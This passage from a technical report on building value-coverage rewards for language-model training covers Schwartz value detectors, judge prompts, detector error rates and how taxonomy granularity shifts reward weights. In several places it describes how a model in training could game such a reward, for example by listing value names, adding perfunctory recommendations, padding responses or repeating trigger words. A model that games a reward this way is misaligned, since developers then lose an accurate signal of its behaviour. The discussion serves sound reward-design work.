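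News and manifestos also differ from a chatbot's advice about a care home. The FULCRA dataset may be closer to the text a reward has to score, since it pairs model outputs with scores for Schwartz's values, as Kim and colleagues note.

### Training a classifier

The usual classifier is a small language model that takes a sentence and produces a separate probability for each of the 19 values. Each value whose probability is above a threshold becomes a label, so a sentence can receive several labels or none.

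The choice of threshold strongly affects how many value mentions a classifier finds. At the default of 0.5, Yeste and Rosso's main classifier found 39 percent fewer than the annotators. Researchers often tune the threshold to maximise F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. At that threshold, the classifier found 28 percent more mentions than the annotators. Setting a separate threshold for each value, so that the classifier assigned that value as often as the annotators had, brought the total within 1 percent of theirs, with about the same F1.

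This only works while new text resembles the annotated sample. Totals for individual languages were still off by 16.5 percent on average, and by up to 45 percent. Reinforcement learning keeps changing what the model writes, so a threshold that is accurate at the start of training may become inaccurate as training continues.

#### Accuracy for each value

*More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) tested two sizes of classifier and three prompted language models on the ValueEval sentences. The table shows the best F1 any system reached for each value. The frequencies come from *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026).

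| Value | Share of sentences | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism: nature | 2.15% | 0.594 |
| Tradition | 1.36% | 0.458 |
| Security: societal | 8.64% | 0.450 |
| Conformity: rules | 6.19% | 0.447 |
| Universalism: concern | 4.89% | 0.432 |
| Power: resources | 5.07% | 0.423 |
| Achievement | 6.38% | 0.395 |
| Security: personal | 2.07% | 0.375 |
| Power: dominance | 4.53% | 0.349 |
| Hedonism | 0.82% | 0.341 |
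| Stimulation | 2.64% | 0.294 |
| Benevolence: caring | 2.28% | 0.292 |
| Benevolence: dependability | 1.95% | 0.287 |
| Universalism: tolerance | 1.04% | 0.262 |
| Face | 1.83% | 0.257 |
| Self-direction: action | 3.52% | 0.212 |
| Humility | 0.24% | 0.179 |
| Self-direction: thought | 1.24% | 0.156 |
| Conformity: interpersonal | 1.35% | 0.133 |

The table overstates how well any single system performs, because it takes the best result for each value from many systems. The best single system in that study averaged 0.314, and an ensemble of three classifiers in the counting study reached about 0.335. The best competition entry, which used the texts in their original languages, scored 0.39.

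Humility is poorly detected and rare, with only 30 examples in the test set. Rarity doesn't fully explain poor detection, since tradition is less common than self-direction: action but has more than twice the F1, perhaps because customs and religion have a more recognisable vocabulary than personal choice. A reward built on such a detector would credit remarks about wildlife fairly reliably, but respect for someone's own ideas almost at random. Training would then favour remarks about wildlife, even if the formula gave both values the same weight.

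#### Context, size and the circle

Reading the whole document instead of one sentence raised average F1 from 0.260 to 0.285 for the smaller classifier and from 0.242 to 0.280 for the larger. The smaller classifier improved most on hedonism, face and tradition. But adding just two sentences on either side reduced the larger classifier's score to 0.207, and the prompted models did slightly worse with whole documents.

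Definitions helped more consistently. The researchers wrote 58 short passages that define the values, advise annotators or contrast similar values, and gave the models the two closest to each input. This raised average F1 by 0.013 to 0.030 for every model in every setting. The smaller classifier improved almost as much with two random passages, so it seems to have benefited from seeing any definitions during training. The prompted model, Gemma 3, improved reliably only with relevant passages.

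Model size made little difference. The larger classifier was not reliably better than the smaller one, and the largest prompted model, with 123 billion parameters, did not clearly beat one with 72 billion.

Using the circle of values didn't noticeably improve accuracy either. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso adjusted a classifier's output to favour neighbouring values and discourage opposing ones. Average F1 barely moved, from 0.2934 to 0.2943. The labels fitted the circle slightly better, which didn't happen with a random ordering of the values. The adjustment could harm a coverage reward, because it makes it harder for a detector to label two opposing values in the same many-sided answer.

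### Prompting a judge model

A prompted judge needs no training data and can use any list of values, including one that contains karma. In the simplest version, the judge decides whether or not a response expresses a given value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini in this way to label responses for Schwartz values.

Evidence on accuracy is mixed. The best prompted models in the ValueEval comparison averaged 0.241, well below a classifier several hundred times smaller than the largest of them. In the counting study, Gemma-2-9B overcounted value mentions by 61 to 86 percent, even with labelled examples in its prompt. *EAVIT* (2025), by contrast, concluded that large language models identify values better than earlier methods. The models prompted in the ValueEval comparisons were open ones from 2024 and 2025, well behind today's best, so a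 current model may do much better, but a developer would have to check this on labelled responses.

#### A prompt for rating 19 values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, needed finer ratings to compare responses with the priorities of individual users. They first tried a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, which they used to label scenarios but found too coarse for this comparison. Their prompt for GPT-4o-mini works as follows:

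1. It lists the 19 values with short definitions and calls them "concepts".
2. It asks how far the text reflects each concept, from 1 ("not like this concept at all") to 6 ("very much like this concept"). Schwartz's portrait questionnaire also has six points, which makes the ratings easier to compare with a user's answers.
3. It explains that a text can reflect a concept by supporting it.
4. It tells the judge to ignore the names of values and rate only the concrete recommendation, actions, trade-offs and reasoning.
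5. It gives some rated examples, then the text, and asks for one rating per concept in a fixed format.

The fourth instruction includes the sentence "A concept name can never increase the score by itself." Compare these two texts about a car-free street:

- "This plan is rooted in benevolence and in a deep respect for tradition."
- "Let carers drive up to their patients' doors, and keep the Saturday market where it has stood for eighty years."

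The first names two values but recommends nothing, so it should get a 1 or 2 for both. The second names neither, but should score highly on benevolence-caring and tradition. Without this rule, a model in training could get a full coverage score by ending every answer with a list of values. The rule doesn't stop the model from adding a perfunctory recommendation for each value, which is harder to detect.

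The judge's prompt would have to change before it could be used to reward Overton pluralism. Poole and Jahanbakhsh told their models to recommend one option clearly, so it made sense to rate the recommendation. A balanced answer may recommend nothing and only report that some residents want to keep the market where it is, so the judge could give it a low rating for tradition. A developer could tell the judge to credit reasons that the answer fairly attributes to other people.

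To check the judge's ratings, 51 people rated six values in each of ten responses, three relevant to the scenario and three supposedly irrelevant. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.48. They gave the supposedly irrelevant values an average of 3.2 out of 6, so people find some trace of a value in many texts where a program detects none.

### Comparing a response with statements about values

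Entailment models predict whether one text implies another. A developer writes a statement for each value, such as "The writer wants people to be safe", and uses the model to check whether the response implies it. The statement can also name a viewpoint, as in "The response gives safety as a reason to oppose gun licensing", which would show whether the response gives each side its own reasons. But the developer has to word a separate statement carefully for each value, or for each pairing of a value and a viewpoint. The ValueEval comparisons above did not include an entailment model, so they don't show how accurate this method is.

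Similarity scoring requires fewer resources. A program measures how close the response's meaning is to each definition, and developers can match viewpoints in the same way. The 58 passages provide a rough test of this method. For sentences that had a value, at least one of the two closest passages concerned a correct value 41.3 percent of the time, compared with about 19 percent for random passages. With whole documents, the figure fell to 32.7 percent.

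That may be good enough for choosing which definitions to show a judge, but it is a poor way to award credit. Similarity mostly reflects the topic, so a sentence that dismisses tradition may be as close to the definition of that value as one that defends it. A bare mention of "benevolence" could also score well, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh's rule is meant to prevent.

### Deciding how much credit to give

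A yes-or-no label gives a half-sentence about an elderly neighbour either the same credit as a whole paragraph or none. A graded score can give it partial credit, and also gives GRPO more differences to learn from when several responses mention the same values.

Graded scores can also add up in misleading ways. Suppose a developer converts ratings from 1 to 6 into credit from 0 to 1, and a response strongly expresses two of the 19 values. If the judge gives each of the other 17 a 2 instead of a 1, they earn 0.2 each, or 3.4 in total, which is more than the 2.0 from the two values the response strongly expresses. A safer rule is to give no credit below a cut-off, such as 4 ("somewhat like this concept"), and to choose the cut-off by comparing the judge's ratings with people's.

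Capping the number of labels is another way to limit stray credit. To label their scenarios, Poole and Jahanbakhsh let each of three judges choose one primary value and up to four secondary ones for each side, then took the majority vote. In a coverage reward, a cap of five would also stop a response from earning credit for a sixth value.

The developer also has to decide whether a response must support a value to get credit for it, or only mention it. Requiring support would penalise a neutral summary of other people's reasons, while crediting any mention would reward a dismissive sentence such as "Some people selfishly care only about their shops". A reasonable compromise is to give credit when the response presents the value as someone's serious reason.

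### One rater or many

People often disagree about which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate posts from X on Schwartz's 19 values, using a scale from 0 to 6. About six people rated each post. Everyone who rated "Not all disabilities are visible!" found universal concern in it, but they disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can know about other people.

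For each post, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between one person's ratings of the values and several other sets of ratings.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on posts where raters agreed most | 0.294 |
| The fine-tuned model, adjusted to that person | 0.334 |

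These correlations understate agreement. Most ratings were zero, so one small difference can change the ranking a lot, and the measure leaves out cases where a rater gave only zeros. Even so, a single rater's labels are a weak standard for testing a detector.

People disagreed most about humility and caring, where one person's rating differed from the others' average by about 1.6 points. They disagreed least about personal security, at 0.4 points, although differences would also be small for a value that hardly anyone finds in any post. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and both kinds of security, how strongly people held a value predicted how they rated it in posts. A team of like-minded annotators could therefore build its own priorities into the detector.

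A judge model can come closer to the raters' average than an individual rater does. On posts with at least four raters, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a typical error of 1.45 points for a language model and 1.74 for an individual. But a judge that is close to the average may still miss values that only a minority of readers see.

#### Keeping disagreement in the training data

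In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers discard disagreement among raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. Raters differed on about 85 percent of the answers.

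The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in several ways and trained seven models on each version with DPO. Keeping every rating lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, about 53 percent more than the 0.158 reduction from majority voting. Averaging the ratings lowered the score by 0.229, using one person's rating lowered it by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous ratings lowered it by 0.039.

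Some of that gap may come from having less data, since requiring unanimity discards most of the answers. But averaging, which also leaves one label per answer, did nearly as well as keeping everything, so the dissenting ratings seem to carry useful information.

Finer rating scales also reduced toxicity more. The reduction was 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a binary scale, though the binary version also had less data because it dropped neutral ratings.

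Ali and colleagues measured toxicity, and their results may not carry over to value coverage. They also found that the training method mattered. When they trained for toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020. Still, keeping individual labels takes little extra work once people have provided them. If two of five raters find humility in a response, majority voting records it as absent. A detector trained on all five labels can learn to score it 0.4, and the developer can then decide how much credit that score deserves.

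### How detector errors inflate coverage

Suppose a response expresses k of the n values on a list. The detector finds a share t of the values that are there and wrongly labels a share f of those that aren't. On average, the measured coverage is

$$\frac{t\,k+f\,(n-k)}{n}$$

If f is 5 percent, the detector will report an average of 0.95 spurious values for a response that expresses none of 19 values. The table is for a response that expresses two values, both of which the detector finds.

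| Values on the list | Average number of spurious values | True coverage | Measured coverage | Chance of at least one spurious value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 34% |
| 19 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 58% |
| 56 | 2.70 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 94% |

The last column also assumes that errors on different values are independent. A finer list would usually split the two real values into more than two, so the table somewhat overstates the effect. But with 56 values, more than half of the credit would be spurious.

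Missed values can offset wrongly reported ones in the average count. If the detector finds only half of the real values on the 19-value list, it reports 1.85 values on average, which is close to the true 2, but almost half of those are wrong. A correct average is therefore poor evidence that the detector is labelling the right values.

Longer responses collect more false labels when a detector labels each sentence and the reward counts a value that appears in any of them. The totals in *Beyond Independent Labels* imply that the classifier wrongly applied about 3 percent of the absent labels to each sentence, although some of these may have been genuine secondary values. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a ten-sentence response that expresses two values would gain between four and five false ones, so the model could raise its reward just by writing more.

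GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any error that is the same for every response in the group, but random errors remain. If four responses each express two values and the detector reports 2, 2, 2 and 3, training will favour the last for a value it doesn't express. Random errors partly cancel over many prompts, but consistent ones don't. If the word "community" always triggers the benevolence label, the model will learn to write "community".

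Errors also distort comparisons between a model before and after training. Suppose a value appears in 6 percent of responses before training and 14 percent after. A detector that finds half of the real cases and wrongly labels 5 percent of the rest would report 7.7 and 11.3 percent, so a rise of 8 points would appear as 3.6. Yeste and Rosso use the same figures to compare news with manifestos. If training also teaches the model phrases that the detector wrongly labels as the value, false detections become more common and the reported gain may be too large. The rate of false detections by Yeste and Rosso's classifier varied between kinds of text. Among sentences that did not express "universalism: concern", it wrongly found that value in 2.8 percent of those from news and 8.1 percent of those from manifestos.

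The remedy is to have people label a sample of each model's responses, then correct that model's total by the detector's average error on the sample. Yeste and Rosso used this method to compare languages. With about 58 labelled documents per language, they detected 86 percent of the clear differences, compared with 49 percent using their best-calibrated counts. The correction still helped with about 22 documents per language, but with about six it did worse than no correction.

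## Choosing how finely to divide values

Changing the granularity of a taxonomy can reverse which of two responses a coverage reward prefers. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job and open a bakery with a friend, and the model writes two responses:

- Response A says that the bakery would let the user invent recipes, set their own hours, build a successful business, live closer to their ageing mother and keep a promise to the friend.
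- Response B says that the bakery would let the user set their own hours, build a successful business and live closer to their mother, but could also use up the savings that protect them if they fall ill.

In Schwartz's 19-value version, A expresses achievement, both kinds of self-direction (thought and action), and both kinds of benevolence (caring and dependability). B expresses achievement, personal security, self-direction in action, and benevolence in the form of caring.

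| Categories on the list | Coverage of A | Coverage of B | GRPO advantage of A | GRPO advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 | −1 | +1 |
| 10 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 4/10 = 0.40 | −1 | +1 |
| 19 | 5/19 = 0.26 | 4/19 = 0.21 | +1 | −1 |

B scores higher with 4 or 10 categories because it includes security, which A leaves out. A scores higher with 19 because it earns two points each for self-direction and benevolence. Only B mentions a risk, so a developer who moved from 10 categories to 19 would start training the model towards the answer that leaves it out.

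The gap between the two responses is 0.25 with 4 categories and 0.05 with 19, but GRPO's scaling makes the update equally strong in both cases. Dr. GRPO, which skips that scaling, would give advantages of ±0.125 with 4 categories and ±0.026 with 19.

Finer lists do produce fewer of the ties that leave GRPO without a training signal. With 4 categories, a response can get only 5 different scores. A list of 19 allows 20, although some of the extra differences will come from detector errors.

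### How a finer list changes the weights

A reward that gives one point per category gives more weight to whichever of the ten original values have more subdivisions. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, sort 56 narrow values from Schwartz's survey into the ten, so we can calculate the weights at that level too. The table shows each original value's share of the maximum reward when every category on the list counts equally.

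| Original value | 10 categories | 19 categories | 56 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 10% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| Benevolence | 10% | 10.5% | 16.1% |
| Security | 10% | 10.5% | 12.5% |
| Achievement | 10% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Tradition | 10% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Self-direction | 10% | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| Power | 10% | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| Conformity | 10% | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Stimulation | 10% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
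| Hedonism | 10% | 5.3% | 3.6% |
| Face and humility | none | 10.5% | none |

Moving from 10 categories to 19 raises universalism's share from 10 to 16 percent and cuts hedonism's from 10 to 5. Achievement's share halves in that step and recovers in the next, although nobody decided that achievement should matter less at one level of detail than at another.

These weights can also reinforce a model's existing leanings. The models that Liscio and colleagues tested already favoured universalism over power. With 56 equally weighted categories, universalism gets 1.8 times as much weight as power, so the reward would push the models further toward universalism.

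The mapping between levels also affects the weights. Chen and Shen put "a spiritual life" and "meaning in life" under benevolence, although Schwartz left spirituality out of his ten values. Responses would therefore have two more ways to earn credit for benevolence, such as by helping a dying patient find meaning.

The problem also arises outside Schwartz's framework. Wu and Bodhwani point out that when a system combines several perspectives with equal weights, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if no one's views have changed.

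### Ways to correct the weights

#### Equal weight for each original value

One correction gives each of the ten original values a tenth of the reward and divides that tenth among its narrower values. Universalism then gets no more of the reward than hedonism. Face and humility have no clear place among the ten, so this calculation leaves them out.

However, this does not restore the preference for B. Response A fully expresses self-direction, achievement and benevolence, and scores 0.30. Response B fully expresses achievement but only half each of self-direction, benevolence and security, and scores 0.25. The scheme gives full credit for a value only if a response expresses every part of it. B loses half the credit for security because it doesn't address the safety of society, which has little to do with a bakery.

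The scheme also shifts the imbalance from the broad values to the narrower ones within them. One remark about pleasure earns a tenth of the reward, while one about wildlife earns only a thirtieth, because nature, tolerance and concern for equality split a single tenth.

Averaging within broader categories is better for reporting results. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) averages scores for 301 narrow values into categories such as Aristotle's virtues, because readers would struggle to see a pattern in 301 separate results. But a category's average stays the same if the score for one narrow value rises and the score for another falls by the same amount.

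#### Diminishing returns

Another option is to give one point for the first narrow value a response expresses under an original value and a smaller amount, d, for the second. Response A then earns 3 + 2d and response B earns 4, so A scores higher only if d is more than one half. A developer can set d anywhere from 0, which is the same as counting the ten original values, to 1, which is the same as counting the narrow ones.

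The assumption is that narrow values under the same original value can partly substitute for each other. That seems reasonable for caring and dependability, which people answering Schwartz's questionnaire did not always separate. It is less reasonable for nature and tolerance, since a sentence about respecting other cultures does not address a reader's worry about wildlife.

#### Scoring at two levels

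A developer can also combine the coverage scores from two lists:

$$r=\lambda\,C_{10}+(1-\lambda)\,C_{19}$$

Here C₁₀ and C₁₉ are the coverage scores with 10 and 19 categories, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Response B scores higher whenever λ is above about 0.34. This scheme assumes that breadth and detail are both worth rewarding and trade off at a fixed rate, but there is no theory for choosing that rate. Even with equal weights, the shorter list has more effect on the total, because one more category adds 0.10 to C₁₀ but only about 0.05 to C₁₉.

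#### Weights based on similarity

The corrections above rely on Schwartz's hierarchy. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) addresses the same problem in benchmarks, where several nearly identical tests can give one skill too much weight. It calculates weights from the distances between items instead, and criticises an earlier method that can give two very similar items completely different weights.

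These weights would suit a list without a hierarchy, such as one written for each prompt. They assume the developer has a good measure of distance, which the paper calls a critical prerequisite. In the experiments below, similarity between values' definitions was a poor predictor of how the values behaved in training.

| Scheme | Response A | Response B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 values, one point each | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
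| 19 values, one point each | 0.26 | 0.21 | A |
| Narrow values, equal weight for each original value | 0.30 | 0.25 | A |
| Diminishing returns, with each further value worth half the one before | 0.30 | 0.30 | Neither |
| Average of the 10-value and 19-value scores | 0.28 | 0.31 | B |

Diminishing returns with d well below one half seem to suit a coverage reward best. They prioritize breadth but still give a response some reward for raising a second concern of the same kind.

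### Merging categories before or after detection

Broad categories could make labelling easier as well as changing the weights. Yeste and Rosso tested this on the ValueEval sentences with hierarchical gating, where a program checks a sentence for narrow values only within the broad groups it has already detected there. They used eight overlapping groups: the four higher-order groups, plus personal focus, social focus, growth and self-protection, which divide the same circle in other ways.

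The programs found broad groups more accurately than narrow values, but not in every case. The average F1 was 0.58 for growth and self-protection and 0.42 for openness to change and conservation. Openness to change alone scored 0.34 and appears in about 8 percent of sentences, while conservation appears in 20 percent. Merging several values therefore doesn't guarantee a category that is common or easy to recognise.

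A strict gate cannot help a program find more of the true cases. Recall is the share of true cases that a program finds, and for any narrow value v,

$$\text{Recall}_{\text{gated}}(v)=\text{Recall}_{\text{direct}}(v)\times P(\text{gate open}\mid v\text{ present and detected directly})$$

The last term is at most 1, so gating can't increase the share of sentences found. If the direct program finds 60 percent of the sentences that express stimulation, and the openness gate is open for 70 percent of the ones it finds, the gated program finds 42 percent. Gating can also remove false labels, so it is worth using if that makes up for the missed sentences.

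Gating did not help in Yeste and Rosso's tests. The best gated program had a lower F1 than the best single direct program in seven of the eight groups. For the values under personal focus, for example, the gated program scored 0.287 and the direct one 0.305. The direct program was significantly better in four groups, and the gated one in none. Yeste and Rosso trained each program only once, and they advise caution about differences of 0.01 to 0.02. They tested only gates that are fully open or closed, so a program that used the broad group as a hint might do better.

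One of their results shows that a filter can make a validation score misleading. When they first removed sentences that seemed to express no value, the validation score for growth and self-protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but the score on the full test set was still 0.58. The apparent gain came from leaving out easy negatives and some sentences whose values the filter had missed.

Merging labels after detection avoids the closed gate. The program looks for all 19 values and counts a broad group as present if it finds any value in the group. But false labels accumulate within a group. If the detector wrongly reports each of a group's five values 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly report the group about 23 percent of the time. The developer should therefore tune the detector's thresholds at the level that earns the reward.

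### How values move together in training

Separate rewards for two values make most sense if training can change one without the other. If rewarding caring raises dependability by the same amount, a separate reward for dependability mainly adds weight to benevolence, the broader value that includes both.

Models seem to represent the broad groups more clearly than the narrower values. Han and colleagues compared directions in the models' activations with Schwartz's circle after rotating and scaling them to fit as well as possible. With the four higher-order groups, the fit was about 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which was better than for random directions or shuffled labels. The fit was lower with the ten values. Han and colleagues attribute this to noise in the finer categories, but some of the difference may arise because four points are easier to match to a circle than ten.

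#### Value Alignment Tax

Chen and Shen measured how steering a model towards or away from one value changes its judgements about others. They used a language model to write 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of the 56 narrow values, it wrote one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, for a total of 29,568 actions. In one scene, a stay-at-home father is making breakfast, and the action that expresses hedonism is pouring plenty of maple syrup over the pancakes.

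The researchers had four models rate actions on a five-point scale before and after steering them towards security, or away from power, stimulation or hedonism, by adding two, four or eight examples to the prompt. They averaged the results for the narrow values within each of the ten original ones. They then calculated how closely the changes in each value followed the changes in each of the others across the test samples. Their overall score, the value alignment tax, is zero when all the values change independently.

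The effect of steering on the target value ranged from −0.18, where the model moved the wrong way, to 0.83, while the tax ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15. Chen and Shen stress that similar gains can come with different taxes, but the differences are small in these runs. For example, steering towards security produced a gain of 0.14 in both Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o-mini, with taxes of 0.11 and 0.13 and standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02.

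The score also depends on the length of the list. If n is the number of values and ρ the typical size of the correlation between two of them, the paper's formula gives

$$\text{tax}=\rho\,\sqrt{n-1}$$

once each value's correlation with itself is left out. (Including it would make every score at least 1.) A tax of 0.12 with ten values therefore corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04. With 56 values and the same typical correlation, the tax would be 0.30. A developer who compared taxes from lists of different lengths could mistake a longer list for a more entangled model.

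Chen and Shen propose a check for this kind of dependence. They calculate the tax for each of the 56 narrow values, combine the results within each original value, and compare the resulting order with the order from the ten-value calculation. They give no correlation for this comparison in the text, so the check is more useful as a method than as evidence. A developer could do the same with coverage, but agreement about the order of the values would not be enough, because responses A and B could still change places.

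Links between values that are weak on average can still matter in particular cases. Conformity, tradition and security were often the values most closely tied to changes in other values. In one example, a model at a free health fair at first offered to guide families to services and watch their children. After the researchers steered it away from power, it also became less helpful, choosing to wait quietly and let families manage on their own.

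#### ValueMap

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects by training models on one value at a time. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work even when the user hopes for praise. These values are narrower than Schwartz's and of a different kind, since they are rules for how an assistant should behave.

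The researchers trained four open models on 49 of the 66 values, one at a time, once with DPO and once with SFT, and then tested each trained model on all 66. Each of the 11,188 test scenarios forced a choice between two values. The score was the fraction of the gap to 100 percent that training closed, so a model that followed a value 60 percent of the time before training and 80 percent afterwards scored 0.5.

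With DPO on Qwen3-8B, training on one value closed 33 percent of the gap on that value and changed the others by an average of 18 percent, up or down. A reward for one value can therefore affect other values more than half as much as the one it targets.

The similarity of two values' descriptions barely predicted whether they would change together, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the model's internal activations when it acted on each value and when it acted against it, and reached 0.45. Even the best methods leave a lot unexplained, but these results are a good reason not to merge two values just because their definitions sound alike.

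Liu and colleagues used the same activations to build ValueMap, a taxonomy that divides the 266 second-level values from Anthropic's study of Claude conversations into four groups: attunement (supporting people and relationships), rigour, stewardship (the welfare of society and third parties) and integrity. They then tested how well ValueMap and two older taxonomies group values with similar training effects. They scored each taxonomy by how many standard deviations its result was above that of random groups of the same sizes.

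| Taxonomy | How its makers grouped the values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ValueMap, 4 groups | Activations when a model applies the value | 2.61 |
| LitmusValues, 16 groups | A language model's judgement, guided by theories of human values | 1.62 |
| *Values in the Wild* | Similarity of descriptions | 0.95 |

ValueMap scored highest overall, including among models from a different family than the one used to build it. Having fewer groups does not explain this, because the score adjusts for group sizes, and LitmusValues, with 16 groups, scored higher than *Values in the Wild*. How values are grouped seems to matter at least as much as the number of groups.

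This tests only how useful a taxonomy is for predicting the effects of training, and developers want other things from a taxonomy too. Two values might always rise together in a model but matter to different people. Merging them wouldn't make the model harder to steer, but it would make it harder to find out whose concerns the model leaves out.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. Models trained on more similar values tended to keep to those values better after the researchers inserted an earlier answer that violated them (a correlation of 0.43). A coverage reward is designed to favor dissimilar values, so its effects might be easier to undo, although mentioning a value in an answer is different from acting on it. Adding near-duplicates to the list would make the set look more consistent without making the dissimilar values harder to undo.

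### High topic coverage, low perspective coverage

The level of analysis can also change which model looks most pluralistic. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared book reviews by people and by models at two levels, using 100 books from Goodreads with 1,500 human reviews of each.

For each book, they split 1,000 of the human reviews into sentences and grouped sentences with similar meanings into topics, or "aspects", such as the pace of the plot. They then counted how many of each review's sentences fell under each topic and used these counts to sort the reviews into five groups, which they call perspectives. The remaining 500 human reviews served as a comparison. Five models wrote 100 reviews per book with each of several prompts. The results below are for prompts that asked the model to write each review as a different person.

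| Source of the reviews | Topics covered | Perspectives covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 97.9% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.2% | 38.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 75.6% | 39.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 69.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.5% | 50.4% |
| People | not reported | 97.6% |

The models rank in exactly the opposite order in the two columns. Gemini mentioned nearly every topic that people raised, but its reviews mostly fell into one or two of the five perspectives, most likely because it mentioned a similar mixture of topics from one review to the next. By contrast, one person might write only about a disappointing ending, and another only about a character they loved.

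A value list can produce the same result. If every answer about car-free streets includes a sentence on safety, one on freedom and one on tradition, coverage of individual values will be high. But no answer will represent the position of someone who puts freedom above everything else. Counting narrower values would not reveal this gap, because the count doesn't measure how the values combine.

The perspectives in this study are rough. The researchers fixed the number of perspectives at five, whereas some methods for grouping voters derive the number from the data. Coverage also varied a lot between books, with standard deviations of 13 to 20 percentage points for the models. The topics are more reliable. When Majer and colleagues added a sentence from another topic to four sentences from a single topic, GPT-4.1 identified the added sentence 72 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent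 for guessing. But some topics contained sentences with opposite opinions of the same thing, so a model could cover such a topic by giving only the favourable view.

### When finer categories stop adding information

If values are divided too finely, people can no longer tell the categories apart. *Entropy-Based Measurement of Value Drift and Alignment Work in Large Language Models* (Fadli, 2025) gives a small example, though its taxonomy covers behaviours rather than values. The main version has five categories: help that respects the user's intentions and safety, help that doesn't, justified refusal, unjustified refusal, and irrelevant answers. Fadli trained a classifier on 1,500 responses labelled by annotators, then compared versions with three and seven categories.

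| Categories | Classifier accuracy | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.8% | not reported |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.87 |
| 7 | 89.1% | 0.72 |

The version with seven categories split unsuitable help into factual errors and conflicts with the user's values. Annotators disagreed more often, and the extra detail did not improve the measurement. The drop in agreement is more informative than a drop in accuracy would be, because accuracy usually falls as categories are added and there are more ways to be wrong.

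The version with three categories was the most accurate and the least useful. It merged suitable and unsuitable help and so lost a distinction that mattered for safety, since it could not detect a model that flatters users or makes things up. It also lowered entropy, the study's measure of how widely responses spread across the categories, by 0.15 to 0.22 nats, but this matters less because merging categories can never raise entropy. A value taxonomy would make the equivalent mistake if it merged personal and societal security for a model that answers questions about immigration, where earlier research found that the two predict different expectations.

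#### Small numbers

Finer categories also contain fewer cases. Suppose a developer labels 500 responses before training and 500 afterwards, and training changes nothing. A value that appears in 2 percent of responses will appear about 10 times in each sample, but chance could easily produce 7 the first time and 13 the second, so the value would seem to have nearly doubled. A broad group that appears in 20 percent of responses might go from 91 to 109 by chance, a rise of only a fifth.

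Testing many categories makes such false discoveries more likely. If the developer tests each one at the usual 5 percent level and the tests are independent, the chance of finding at least one change where there is none is 19 percent with 4 categories, 62 percent with 19 and 94 percent with 56.

Training data can run short in the same way. Chen and Shen's training set has 3,398 examples for universalism and 748 for hedonism, because universalism contains nine of the 56 narrow values and hedonism contains two. When they fine-tuned a model on hedonism with SFT, they obtained one stable checkpoint, compared with six for each of the other values, so they could not estimate how much the hedonism result would vary.

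Dividing people as well as values leaves even less data for each average. A survey of 1,200 people split by five age bands, two genders and four religions has 40 groups with an average of 30 people each. If half the people in a group of 30 choose an option, the standard error is 9 percentage points. With 19 values per group, there would be 760 averages to interpret, and some would differ widely by chance. A model trained to reproduce those differences would learn stereotypes that the data don't support.

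Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the size of each group, comparing coarse and fine estimates on the same questions, and checking questions on which groups give similar answers. A model that finds disagreement there has invented it. They also suggest partial pooling, which moves an estimate from a small category towards the average for the broader one. A simple version is

$$\text{pooled estimate}=\frac{n\times\text{narrow estimate}+m\times\text{broad estimate}}{n+m}$$

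Here n is the number of cases in the narrow category and m sets the weight given to the broad one. Suppose a narrow value seems to have risen by 12 points, based on 10 cases, while its broader category rose by 2. With m at 40, the pooled estimate is a rise of 4 points. The method assumes that narrow values in the same category tend to behave alike, so it could hide a real difference between personal and societal security. A developer should state that assumption and publish the unpooled figures too.

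### Choosing and reporting a level

For a general assistant that uses Schwartz's values, a sensible starting point is to label responses with the 19 values, base most of the reward on the original ten, and report results at both levels. Four groups are too few for the reward, because a response can reach full coverage with four short remarks. The list of 56 is more useful for finding gaps than for scoring, since most of its categories will contain very few cases. A developer can adjust that starting point as follows:

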